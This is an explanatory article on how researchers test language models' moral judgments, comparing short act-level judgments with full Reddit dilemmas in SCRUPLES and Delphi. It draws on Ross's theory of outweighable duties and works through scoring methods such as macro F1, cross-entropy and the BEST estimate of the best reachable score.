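# Simple moral judgments and complex moral dilemmas in language models

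## What are ethical building blocks, and what makes a moral case complex?

An ethical building block is a moral judgment about one briefly described act, such as "lying to a friend is wrong". A complex case is a situation with several people, acts and circumstances, in which more than one norm applies. A norm is a standard that counts for or against an act across many situations. Researchers use both building blocks and complex cases to test the moral judgments of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The phrase "building blocks" comes from *SCRUPLES*, for which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected moral disputes from the internet forum Reddit. They concluded that models could learn "simpler ethical building blocks" but that the full stories remained hard for them.

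Most people would call "not repaying a loan" wrong if they were told nothing else. Now suppose that Ana borrowed 500 dollars from her friend Ben and promised to return it by June. In May she lost her job, and she had only enough money left to repay Ben or buy her son's medicine. She bought the medicine and falsely told Ben that the transfer was on its way. At a party in April, Ben had told her that she could forget about the money, but he had been drinking, and Ana is not sure he meant it. Ben is late on his own rent, and Ana's sister says that Ana spent a week at the beach in March. Deciding whether Ana was in the wrong requires a verdict, which is an overall judgment that takes all the considerations into account. Two careful people could read the whole account and reach different verdicts.

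The same dispute can supply a building block or a complex case, depending on how much of it a researcher keeps. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) took many of their short descriptions of acts from the titles of posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They removed the standard opening from the titles, leaving phrases such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account". They left out the several hundred words under each title, which included the history of the relationship and the narrator's excuses.

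### How researchers get a moral judgment out of a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training on a huge body of text adjusts those values until the network predicts the next word well. Nobody writes moral rules into it at this stage, so any ability it has to handle moral questions comes from the large amount people have written about subjects such as lying, stealing and unpaid debts.

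From there, researchers have two main methods. In fine-tuning, they train the network further on labelled examples. For example, the network receives "not repaying a loan", and the training procedure compares its output with the label "wrong" that human annotators chose, then adjusts the network slightly to make that label more likely next time. In prompting, they leave the network unchanged and put the question in words to a general-purpose model, sometimes preceded by a few worked examples.

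A score means different things depending on whether the model was fine-tuned or only prompted. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. On examples held back from that collection, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models need explicit moral teaching. But part of the gap may exist because Delphi was trained on the collection's phrasing and its annotators' habits, while GPT-3 had only what fitted into a prompt. GPT-3's score also doesn't show how well the general models of 2026 would do.

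### Predicting a judgment and being right

With either method, an output is "correct" if it matches a label that records what some group of people thought. Most of this research is therefore descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right or wrong, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right or wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* makes the same distinction about what is good or bad.

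An anthropologist can describe a society's moral code without following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* points out that an outsider who accepts such a description has not yet learned anything about how to behave. Even if a language model predicts perfectly that the members of some clan approve of lying to strangers, lying to strangers may still be wrong. The entry compares this to food. People count some things as food that do not nourish them and refuse others that would, so a complete list of what people eat would not settle what it is rational to eat.

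Human judgments could still be evidence about right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science. He allowed that some convictions would turn out to be illusions, as some perceptions do, when they clashed with others that stood up better to reflection. Reddit users voting on a stranger's quarrel may not be the people he had in mind. When a model disagrees with the majority of these users, either the model or the majority may be wrong.

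### Ross on duties that can be outweighed

Ross also gave the most useful account of how a simple moral claim relates to a verdict. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) starts from a case in which a person has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and, on the way, could help the victims of an accident, but only by breaking the promise. Immanuel Kant held that the duty to keep promises has no exceptions, which implies that the person should not stop to help, and few people accept that answer. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. That gives the right answer here, but Ross thought it gave the wrong reason.

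Ross argued against Moore with an example in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. All other consequences are equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it, so the promise must have moral weight apart from the good it brings about.

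He called that force a prima facie duty. An act has it because it is a certain kind of act, such as keeping a promise, and the act would be one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. He provisionally listed seven such duties: fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Philosophers today usually speak of pro tanto reasons, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other.

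Ross wrote that an act that breaks a promise "tends to be wrong", and that the same act may tend to be right because it relieves distress. Each tendency comes from one element of the act, but whether the act is actually right depends on its whole nature. He compared this to a body under several forces, each of which tends to move it in one direction, while its actual path depends on all of them. Physics has a rule for combining forces, but Ross held that for duties "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is right on the whole. He likened this conclusion to a judgment of a poem, which nobody reaches by logical steps from the poem's particular beauties and defects.

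John Rawls later complained that a theory which lists principles but gives no way to weigh them is "but half a conception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this remark alongside Ross's defence that loyalty to the facts matters more than having a systematic theory. Ross also answered that his rivals had the same problem, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. The dispute matters in practice for machine learning. If Ross was right, nobody can write down the rule that leads from building blocks to verdicts, and a model has to learn how to weigh them from examples, if it can.

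On this account, "not repaying a loan is wrong" is true as a statement about a tendency, but it does not settle what Ana should have done. Ross also thought that people can be certain of the general principles but never of the verdict in a particular case. If Ross is right, people too should be surer of building blocks than of complex cases, so a similar difference in a model is not by itself a sign of a defect specific to machines.

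### Three ways in which simple elements combine

The elements of Ana's story combine in different ways, and some of them accumulate. She failed to repay Ben and lied to him about the transfer. Suppose she also complained to their friends that he was pestering her. Each act counts against her, and someone who judges her conduct as a whole will consider them together, though whether this is literally addition is disputed.

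Others conflict. Buying the medicine fulfilled her duty to her son and broke her promise to Ben, in a single act. A model may have learned that breaking a promise is wrong and that caring for a sick child is good, and still have no way to reach a verdict, because the two building blocks supply directions and the conflict calls for weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* illustrates this with a promise to meet a friend at a café and a child in a burning building. If the promise has a weight of 25 units and the child's life 100, the promise loses. (The entry uses the numbers for illustration only, and whether reasons have exact weights is controversial.)

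Ben's remark at the party, "You can forget about the money", is a modifier, a fact that changes how much another fact counts, or in which direction. If Ben meant it, there is no longer any debt. But the remark is neither a wrong that Ana did nor a duty she fulfilled, so a researcher who asked people to rate it alone would learn almost nothing. Consent is the standard example of a modifier. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, describes it as a capacity that every day "turns trespasses into dinner parties". Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes another line of hers that fits a loan better, that consent turns "a theft into a gift".

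Philosophers often draw a finer distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with light switches and dimmers. Coercion acts as a switch. A promise made under threat may give no reason at all to do what one promised, so its 25 units drop to zero. A dimmer only raises or lowers a reason's weight. For example, the reason to help someone is weaker if he needs help through his own fault. Some facts appear to reverse a reason. A person's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help him with it, but not if he enjoys humiliating people. "Modifier" here covers all of these. Modifiers can also act on one another. Hurd argues that coerced consent is not consent, so if Ana had threatened Ben into releasing her from the debt, she would still owe it. Ben's drinking raises a milder doubt about whether his consent counts.

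Ana does nothing wrong whether the medicine outweighed the debt or Ben cancelled it, but what she owes him afterwards differs. Ross observed that people who rightly break a promise still feel compunction and recognise a duty to make it up to the other person. If the medicine outweighed the debt, Ana therefore owes Ben an explanation now and 500 dollars later, but if he cancelled it, she owes him nothing. A dataset that records only "not wrong" omits this difference, so a model could get a perfect score on it without distinguishing the two cases.

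A short text can describe a morally complex case. Delphi classified "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. The last two phrases differ in one word, so experimenters can change the moral structure of a case while holding its length almost fixed. This matters because length and moral complexity tend to grow together in real disputes.

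### What else grows with complexity

A full account of a quarrel is longer than a one-line description of an act, and much of the extra text has no bearing on the verdict. The account usually comes from one of the parties. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, the narrator shut the door on a salesman who had not yet spoken, and all seven commenters who voted put the salesman in the wrong without hearing from him. Decisive facts may also be missing, which is why the forum lets readers vote for "more information needed". And readers disagree more about some stories than others. Any of these features could make a model fail on a complex case even if it handled the moral structure well.

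In the largest survey of such material, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) gathered 108,307 posts from the same forum, r/AmItheAsshole. They grouped the posts statistically by shared words and named the groups by hand, which gave 47 topics, including family, money, communication and manners. They then showed posts to 285 people and asked which of four candidate topics fitted each one. Participants chose 1.70 topics per post on average, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that most of the dilemmas combine at least two topics, such as family and money.

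The exact figure depends on the set-up, and the average fell to 1.43 when two of the four candidates were random. Topics also differ from norms. A post about family and money might involve only a broken promise, while a post about money alone might involve a conflict between fairness and kindness. Still, Nguyen and colleagues found hints that topics interact. Winning comments that blamed the narrator used sanctity words more often in posts about both family and money than in posts about either topic alone. This is weak evidence for modifiers at work, because they counted words from a fixed dictionary and found no moral words in 43% of the winning comments. The posts also come from a self-selected group, and the forum's rules exclude violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy.

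Nguyen and colleagues incidentally found that posts averaged 433 words when readers blamed everyone, 401 when they cleared the narrator, and 371 when they blamed only the narrator. This matters for interpreting a model's score, because a program could get a weak clue to the verdict just by counting words. They also cite Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), who found that narrators who describe themselves in the passive voice are more likely to escape blame.

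Regularities like these are surface patterns, meaning features of wording, length or format that predict the label but have no bearing on right and wrong. They could explain a model's success on short acts, since a network could learn only that phrases containing "not repaying" usually carry the label "wrong". Alternatively, the model may have learned norms, so that its answer depends on the debt, the promise and whatever alters their force. Both hypotheses predict the same answer to "not repaying a loan", but they make different predictions about Ana. A model that had learned the norm should judge her failure to pay differently if Ben had released her from the debt soberly and in writing, but not if the story merely gained a hundred words about the weather at the beach. A model that relied on surface patterns could easily change its answer because of the added words and ignore the release.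 A single model may also have learned some norms and only the usual wording of others.

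## Where does the contrast come from, and how large was it?

The contrast comes from an experiment that Lourie and colleagues posted online in August 2020 and published in 2021 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They built two datasets from the same Reddit posts. The Anecdotes are the full stories, while the Dilemmas are pairs of short descriptions of acts and so, despite their name, are the simple cases. The best model came close to human performance on the Dilemmas but stayed well below it on the Anecdotes. However, the two tasks differ in several ways besides complexity, and the size of the gap depends on how one measures it.

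### The stories and the pairs

The Anecdotes are 32,766 forum posts from November 2018 to April 2019. Readers vote by putting an abbreviation in a comment, and Lourie and colleagues used software to collect 626,714 of these votes. They converted each vote into one of five labels for who was in the wrong: OTHER (54.4% of the votes in a sample of 2,500 stories), AUTHOR (29.8%), NOBODY (8.9%), EVERYBODY (4.8%) and INFO (2.1%), for readers who want more information. A vote that the narrator is "not the asshole" counts as OTHER, even if the voter accuses nobody else. The label with the most votes becomes the story's official label. The median story has eight votes, though a few have thousands.

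In the story of the salesman at the door, the narrator explains that the man wore an insurance company's uniform and carried flyers. The narrator already had insurance and thought refusing at once saved them both time. A friend called this rude, but all the voters sided with the narrator. Without the narrator's explanation, the act is "closing the door in a salesperson's face", which sounds worse.

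Some stories require the reader to infer the harm. In one, a gym-goer asks whether it was wrong to design a whole workout around one type of machine, of which the gym has five. The post doesn't mention anyone having to wait, but five of the nine voters blamed the gym-goer, presumably because the workout takes 30 to 45 minutes and the gym gets busy. Other stories divide people. When a narrator kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife, seven voters blamed the narrator and eight did not, so the official label is OTHER by one vote.

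For the Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues extracted the act from each story's title and paired the acts at random. They then asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, which act in each pair was less ethical. Workers first had to pass a screening that estimated their reliability from their agreement with one another. The researchers collected five judgments for every pair, and five more for the pairs reserved for evaluation. One pair consisted of asking a toddler's mother and grandmother to keep the child quiet in a library and "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs". All five workers who judged this pair said the library request was less ethical.

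There were probably more than the 10,000 Dilemmas that Lourie and colleagues report. Jiang and colleagues, who reused the Dilemmas to train Delphi, counted 28,000 pairs. The larger figure also fits the original paper's report that "wanting" is the main verb of 6,608 acts in the training set, or 14% of the total. That implies about 47,000 acts, or 23,600 pairs, in the training set alone.

### Two ways of scoring a prediction

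One of the two scores is macro F1. For each label $j$, precision $P_j$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall $R_j$ is the share of the cases with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them, and macro F1 averages the result over all $K$ labels:

$$F1_j = \frac{2P_jR_j}{P_j+R_j}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} F1_j$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 averages the labels' F1 scores with equal weight, however rare each label is. On the Anecdotes test stories, a program that always answers OTHER gets an F1 of zero on the four remaining labels and a macro F1 of only 0.161. That score implies that OTHER is the official label of about 67% of the test stories, so the program's accuracy would be about 67% even though it never reads the stories.

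Macro F1 compares the model's top choice with the official label, so it treats an 8–7 vote exactly like a 7–0 vote. Lourie and colleagues therefore preferred cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gave to the votes that people actually cast. If story $i$ has $N_i$ votes, of which $Y_{ij}$ are for label $j$, and the model gives that label the probability $\hat p_{ij}$, the cross-entropy over $M$ stories is

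$$H = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\ln \hat p_{ij}$$

A lower cross-entropy is better. On the salesman's story, where every vote was for OTHER, a model that gives OTHER a probability of 70% scores 0.36, and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30. On the story of the cheating friend, even a model that predicts the 7–8 split exactly scores 0.69, because no prediction can give a high probability to both answers. So cross-entropy cannot reach zero when people disagree, and a score such as 1.030 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score a model could reach.

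### Estimating the best reachable score

Lourie and colleagues estimated that value with a method they named BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). The target for a model is the score of an imagined oracle that is given, for every story, the share of the whole community that would choose each label. The oracle still makes errors because it isn't given which few people happened to vote.

Nobody knows the true shares $p_i$ for a story, so Lourie and colleagues inferred them from the votes with two assumptions:

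$$Y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(p_i, N_i), \qquad p_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$$

The first assumption is that each voter picks a label independently, with probabilities $p_i$. The second is that these probabilities vary from story to story according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to one. Its parameters $\alpha$, one per label, describe how common each label is and how much the probabilities vary between stories.

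The calculation starts by finding the values $\hat\alpha$ that make the observed votes most probable. Adding a story's own votes to $\hat\alpha$ then gives a range of plausible shares for that story. After a 7–0 vote these shares are probably close to unanimity, but seven people might also have agreed by chance. The program draws possible shares from this range, scores them as if they were the oracle's predictions, and repeats the process thousands of times. The average is BEST:

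$$\text{BEST} = \mathbb{E}_{p \mid Y,\hat\alpha}\left(\ell(p,Y)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is any chosen score, such as cross-entropy. The Allen Institute for AI's online calculator, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, includes two examples with two questions each. If the votes are 1–3 and 4–0, the estimated best accuracy is 0.89. If they are 3–2 and 0–5, it falls to 0.76, mostly because the 3–2 vote is almost evenly split.

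Lourie and colleagues tested BEST in simulations of the Anecdotes where they knew the oracle's true score. BEST was off by 0.1% for cross-entropy and 0.6% for macro F1, and the macro F1 error rose to 3.1% with only three votes per case. They assumed that people vote independently, which may not be true on Reddit, where comments appear below the reply form and a reader can look at earlier verdicts before voting. If voters copy one another, the votes look more unanimous than the community is, and BEST overestimates what a model could achieve.

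The oracle always picks the most probable label, which the Allen Institute for AI concedes may not be the best strategy for every score. Since macro F1 rewards success on rare labels, a model might score higher by sometimes guessing INFO or EVERYBODY when OTHER is more likely. BEST is therefore a reasonable target for macro F1, but it estimates a true limit only for cross-entropy.

### Divisive cases and unsure models

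Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw outputs $z_{ij}$ into probabilities:

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

The Allen Institute for AI's *Norms*, a demonstration of the Scruples models, explains the problem with this. If a model gives AUTHOR a probability of 72%, it could be predicting that 72% of people would blame the author, or that there is a 72% chance everyone would. In the first case the community is divided, and in the second the model lacks information.

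Lourie and colleagues separated the two with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer. They took $\hat\alpha_{ij} = e^{z_{ij}}$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution for that one story, so the model predicts a whole range of possible vote shares. They trained the network to make the actual vote counts as probable as possible under

$$P(Y_i) = \frac{N_i!\,\Gamma(A_i)}{\Gamma(N_i + A_i)}\prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_{ij}+\hat\alpha_{ij})}{Y_{ij}!\,\Gamma(\hat\alpha_{ij})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_j \hat\alpha_{ij}$$

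where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The average predicted share for a label is $\hat\alpha_{ij}/A_i$, which is identical to the softmax probability. What the layer adds is the total $A_i$: the larger it is, the surer the model is about the shares.

For example, with two possible answers and five voters, parameters of (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) both give each answer an average share of one half. With (50, 50), the model predicts with high confidence that the community is evenly divided, and the probability of a unanimous vote is only 7%. With (0.1, 0.1), it predicts a near-unanimous community that is equally likely to favor either answer, and the probability of a unanimous vote is 83%. A softmax layer would output 50% for each answer in both cases.

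The Allen Institute for AI also shows outputs from the trained models. For the pair "Volunteering at my school" and "Fighting with my sibling", the parameters were 0.58 and 12.40, so the model predicted that about 96% of people would call the fight less ethical. For a two-sentence story by someone who always forgets to text friends back, the five parameters added up to only 2.9. AUTHOR was the most likely verdict, at 40%, but the low total meant that the model had little confidence in how the votes would split.

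The Dirichlet layer made little difference to the scores. On the Anecdotes, it lowered the test cross-entropy of RoBERTa, the stronger of the study's two language models, from 1.046 to 1.030. Lourie and colleagues also tried an ordinary softmax layer trained on the vote shares instead of the official label. On the development stories (the sample used for tuning), it matched the Dirichlet layer's cross-entropy of 1.027 and had a higher macro F1, 0.346 against 0.296. The improvement therefore probably came from training on all the votes. Cross-entropy depends only on the average predicted shares, so it does not measure whether the model's predictions had high certainty in the right cases.

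### The scores

RoBERTa is a network that Facebook researchers released in 2019. It was trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. The large version used here has about 350 million adjustable values, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The scores below are for the test sets. The word model is a simple statistical classifier that looks only at short sequences of words or characters.

| | Dilemmas, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy |
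|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 0.342 | – | 0.161 | – |
| Equal probability for every label | – | 0.693 | – | 1.609 |
| Word model | 0.643 | 0.660 | 0.192 | 1.609 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet layer | 0.783 | 0.566 | 0.302 | 1.030 |
| Human | 0.804 | – | 0.490 | – |
| BEST | 0.846 | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.742 |

RoBERTa's macro F1 was 0.021 below the human score on the Dilemmas and 0.188 below it on the Anecdotes. There is no human score for cross-entropy, because it is hard to get people to state what percentage of a community would choose each label. The human score is also a weak target for divisive cases, because a person who gives a sensible answer to a question that splits the community will often disagree with the majority. On the Anecdotes, the human score is far below BEST. RoBERTa's macro F1 was 0.063 below BEST on the Dilemmas and 0.405 below it on the Anecdotes.

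These figures come from a 2019 model, and few people have tried to improve on them in the same format. The public leaderboard for the Anecdotes lists only two models, both entered by Lourie and colleagues in 2022. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *ProMoral-Bench* and found best accuracies of 59% to 66% on Scruples stories and 92% to 96% on short moral cases. Accuracy is not comparable with macro F1, however.

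### How much of the distance did the model cover?

Macro F1 makes the gap look enormous. Cross-entropy, which Lourie and colleagues considered the better measure, can make it disappear. They did not publish the following calculation, but it needs only their scores. It takes the distance from a baseline that ignores the text to BEST, and asks what share of it the model covered:

$$\text{share covered} = \frac{H_{\text{baseline}} - H_{\text{model}}}{H_{\text{baseline}} - H_{\text{BEST}}}$$

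A baseline that gives every label the same probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ with two labels and $\ln 5 = 1.609$ with five. On the Dilemmas, RoBERTa covered $(0.693 - 0.566)/(0.693 - 0.498)$, or 65%, of the distance from this baseline to 0.498. On the Anecdotes, it covered $(1.609 - 1.030)/(1.609 - 0.742)$, or 67%, of the distance to 0.742, so by this measure there is almost no gap between the two.

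But equal probabilities are a much weaker opponent on the Anecdotes. Anyone who has seen the totals knows that OTHER gets more than half of the votes and INFO about 2%, and can use those percentages as the prediction for every story. The cross-entropy of this strategy is roughly the entropy of the label frequencies:

$$-\sum_j f_j \ln f_j \approx 1.134$$

where $f_j$ is the share of all votes that went to label $j$. RoBERTa's 1.030 is only a little better. From this baseline it covered $(1.134 - 1.030)/(1.134 - 0.742)$, or about 27% of the distance. Most of its apparent progress from 1.609 could therefore have come from learning which labels are common. The Dilemmas offer no such shortcut, because the order of the two acts is random. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, the commoner answer was correct only 51.8% of the time, so the share there stays at 65%.

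| Baseline | Dilemmas | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label (cross-entropy) | 65% | 67% |
| Label frequencies (cross-entropy) | 65% | about 27% |
| Always the commonest label (macro F1) | 88% | 26% |

The 27% is approximate because the label frequencies come from pooling all the votes on the development stories, so a story with a thousand votes counts far more than one with eight. The published scores instead give each story equal weight. The share would be 20% if the true baseline on the test stories were 1.10 and 33% if it were 1.17, both still far below 65%.

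Lourie and colleagues included a baseline meant to predict from label frequencies. But its published cross-entropy on the Anecdotes is 1.609, the same as for equal probabilities, because their calibration step flattened the predictions of any model that did worse than equal guessing. Their results therefore lack the most important comparison here, which is with label frequencies. When that comparison is included, the gap between the two tasks is large in cross-entropy as well as in macro F1. RoBERTa learned a good deal about which of two short acts people find worse, but rather little about whom they blame in a particular story.

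### What else differs between the two tasks

Complexity is only one possible reason for the gap. The Anecdotes also have five labels, three of them rare, while the Dilemmas have two. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) removed this difference by merging the verdicts on 97,000 posts from the same forum into two labels, according to whether the readers blamed the narrator. They fine-tuned BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and it was right 62% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both labels, where guessing gives 50%. In Scruples, a larger version of BERT had reached a macro F1 of 0.720 on the Dilemmas. The comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but the stories evidently remain hard with two labels.

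Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, seem to have found the opposite. They also used two labels, and reported accuracies of up to 88% on balanced sets of posts. But on their full collection of about 110,000 posts, the same kinds of model reached 78%, the same accuracy as always judging the narrator not to be at fault. Two of the four models gave that judgment for every post.

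The high scores probably have little to do with morality. Alhassan and colleagues built two balanced sets, one of medium-length posts and one of long posts, each supposedly with 24,000 posts in which readers blamed the narrator. The full collection contains only 24,105 such posts, so nearly all of them must appear in both sets, whatever their length, while the posts that clear the narrator were selected for length. If so, a model could separate the labels in the long-post set largely by noticing that short posts always blame the narrator. This would also explain why RoBERTa did better on that set, which puzzled Alhassan and colleagues.

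The questions differ too. A worker who compares the parsley with the library only has to rank the two acts, and may think neither is wrong. A Reddit voter has to decide whether the narrator is to blame, and whether anyone else is. People who agree on every ranking could still disagree about how bad an act must be to deserve blame.

The judges also differed. Mechanical Turk workers were paid to answer and had passed a screening that favoured people who agreed with others. Reddit users chose which stories to comment on and could read earlier comments. A model has to learn how the group that labelled its data tends to judge, and the screened workers may have been easier to predict.

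An average story has about 411 words and punctuation marks, while the acts in the Dilemmas are single phrases. RoBERTa could process at most 512 tokens at a time, and its tokens are often only parts of words, so Lourie and colleagues had to cut off the longer stories, though they do not report how many. In the later collection by Alhassan and colleagues, up to a quarter of the posts were longer than 512 words. Cutting off the end of a story may remove the fact that settles it, and the resulting error would have nothing to do with moral judgment.

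Lourie and colleagues had the impression that random matching often made the Dilemmas harder, because the acts come from unrelated situations and often neither is clearly worse. In one pair, workers split 3–2 over whether it is worse to make a roommate pay for food or to be hurt that a friend had an abortion. Random matching can also make the choice easy by pairing a serious wrong with something trivial. In one such pair, all five workers thought that "not escorting my sister home" was worse than "getting upset with customer service". Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 more workers to judge the same 20 pairs, to see whether a few underlying traits, such as a greater concern for fairness, could explain who disagreed with whom. A simple statistical model of such traits explained little. BEST's macro F1 of 0.846 also shows that many of the pairs were contested, so one cannot dismiss RoBERTa's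 result on the Dilemmas as a success on trivial questions.

### How far do single words go?

More seriously, the model may not have needed any moral knowledge for the Dilemmas. Lourie and colleagues checked this by testing several crude methods. Choosing the act with the shorter description was no better than guessing. A classifier that used only features of style, such as punctuation and the frequency of nouns and verbs, reached a macro F1 of 0.524. But the word model, which on the Dilemmas uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each act, reached 0.643.

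The word model closed 60% of the gap in macro F1 between always choosing the same answer and BEST, while RoBERTa closed 88%. On cross-entropy, the word model closed only 17% and RoBERTa 65%. The results differ because macro F1 gives full credit for a correct choice even when the model rates it only slightly more probable than the alternative. The worse act can often be identified from words alone, but only with low confidence, and words are little help in predicting how many people would agree.

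To find out which words matter, Lourie and colleagues identified the main verb of each act in the training set. There were 1,520 different verbs. For each one they compared how often it appeared in the act that workers found less ethical and in the act they found more ethical:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{verb} \mid \text{less ethical})}{P(\text{verb} \mid \text{more ethical})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the verb appears more often in the worse act than in the better one. In a test that shuffled the labels 100,000 times, 23 verbs had ratios that were unlikely to have arisen by chance. "Ruining" had a ratio of 5.11, with 92 appearances in the worse act and 18 in the better one. "Lying" had a ratio of 2.75 and "stealing" 2.73. "Ordering" had a ratio of 0.10, probably because it usually refers to food.

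Surprisingly, "helping" appears in the worse act almost twice as often as in the better one, and "caring" and "inviting" show the same pattern. People are probably asking whether it was wrong *not* to help someone, and the analysis dropped the "not". So a verb may predict the label well because of the kind of question people bring to Reddit, and a model that had learned only this pattern would misjudge an ordinary sentence about helping a neighbour.

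The strongest verbs are also rare. "Ruining" is the main verb in 110 of roughly 47,000 acts. The most common verb, "wanting", appears in the better act 57% of the time, so it barely helps predict which act is better. Lourie and colleagues concluded that in many cases the rest of the phrase must play a major role, and RoBERTa's lead over the word model supports this conclusion. "Not escorting my sister home" is bad because of the "not" and the sister, so a model has to combine the words to judge it correctly. But RoBERTa's lead doesn't show that it had learned a norm about looking after one's family, because combinations of words can also be surface patterns.

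On the Anecdotes, classifiers based on single words did little better than chance. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.229, against 0.191 for guessing at random in proportion to the label frequencies. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the stories, in which people do several things and give reasons for them. A story may contain the word "lying" because the narrator lied, was lied to, or considered lying and decided against it.

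Lourie and colleagues cautiously concluded that the difficulty of the Anecdotes "might have more to do with challenges in understanding the complex narratives" than with a failure to learn basic ethical judgments. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they are also consistent with RoBERTa never having fully learned those judgments. It may have done well on the Dilemmas partly because a few words carry the moral charge of a short phrase, and badly on the Anecdotes because relying on such words no longer worked.

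An experiment that changed only the complexity of a case, with the same judges, question and labels, could help decide between them. Another approach would be to train a model on the Dilemmas and see whether this helps it with the Anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues prepared for this by splitting the two datasets in the same way, so that no act from a test story would appear in the training pairs. But in their published experiments, they fine-tuned a separate model for each task.

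## Does training on short moral judgments carry over to new combinations?

Training on short moral judgments carries over in part. Models trained this way can usually judge an act correctly when a short phrase adds a familiar excuse. They did much worse, at least in 2022, on exceptions that depend on the purpose of a rule. Neither result shows whether a model can combine two norms it saw only separately in training, because the best-known studies did not keep the combinations out of the training data.

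### An experiment that could settle it

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", where a norm against lying competes with a norm against hurting loved ones. To test whether a model can combine the two, researchers would train it on many lies that have nothing to do with anyone's feelings and many hurtful acts that involve no lie. They would remove every case that has both from the training data, then test the model on the cases they removed.

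The model must judge new examples of each norm correctly when the norms are tested separately. Otherwise, a failure on the combined cases wouldn't show that the model can't combine the norms. The combined cases must also include both acceptable and unacceptable lies told to spare feelings. If lying were always the greater wrong in the test, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring feelings.

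Training on no conflicts is probably too strict a test, because the labels don't show how much each norm matters, and even a careful person could not work out from them which norm should win. A fairer test would include other conflicts in training. Ten norms make 45 pairs, and researchers could train on 40 of them and test on the other five. The training data would then include lying weighed against promises, and feelings weighed against fairness, but never lying against feelings. Comparing this model with one trained on all 45 pairs would show how much the missing five matter.

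Withholding a combination from training is hard because researchers control the fine-tuning data, but the underlying model was already trained on a great deal of text about white lies. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests two fine-tuned agents, one "rational" and one "moral", on a conflict outside their training contexts, in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or some pedestrians. This does test transfer, but the paper acknowledges that commercial models such as GPT-4o have already had safety training, which may shape their answers. An invented norm would avoid most of this problem, because nobody has written about its exceptions.

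Few researchers seem to have studied this question directly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of curated scenarios. A model can match those judgments by combining norms or by recalling a similar scenario, so a match alone doesn't show which it did.

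### Delphi

Delphi is the largest attempt to teach a model morality through short judgments. Jiang and colleagues started with T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable values. They took a version that had been trained further on common-sense questions and fine-tuned it on their 1.7 million moral judgments. The common-sense training made little difference.

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% comes from asking people whether its free-text answers were plausible. On the harder task of sorting acts into good, bad and discretionary (up to the individual), Jiang and colleagues report 80.4% for Delphi, 49.9% for GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt, and 40.6% for always choosing the most common label. In the 2025 version, they added two newer general models to the headline comparison. Without any examples in their prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%.

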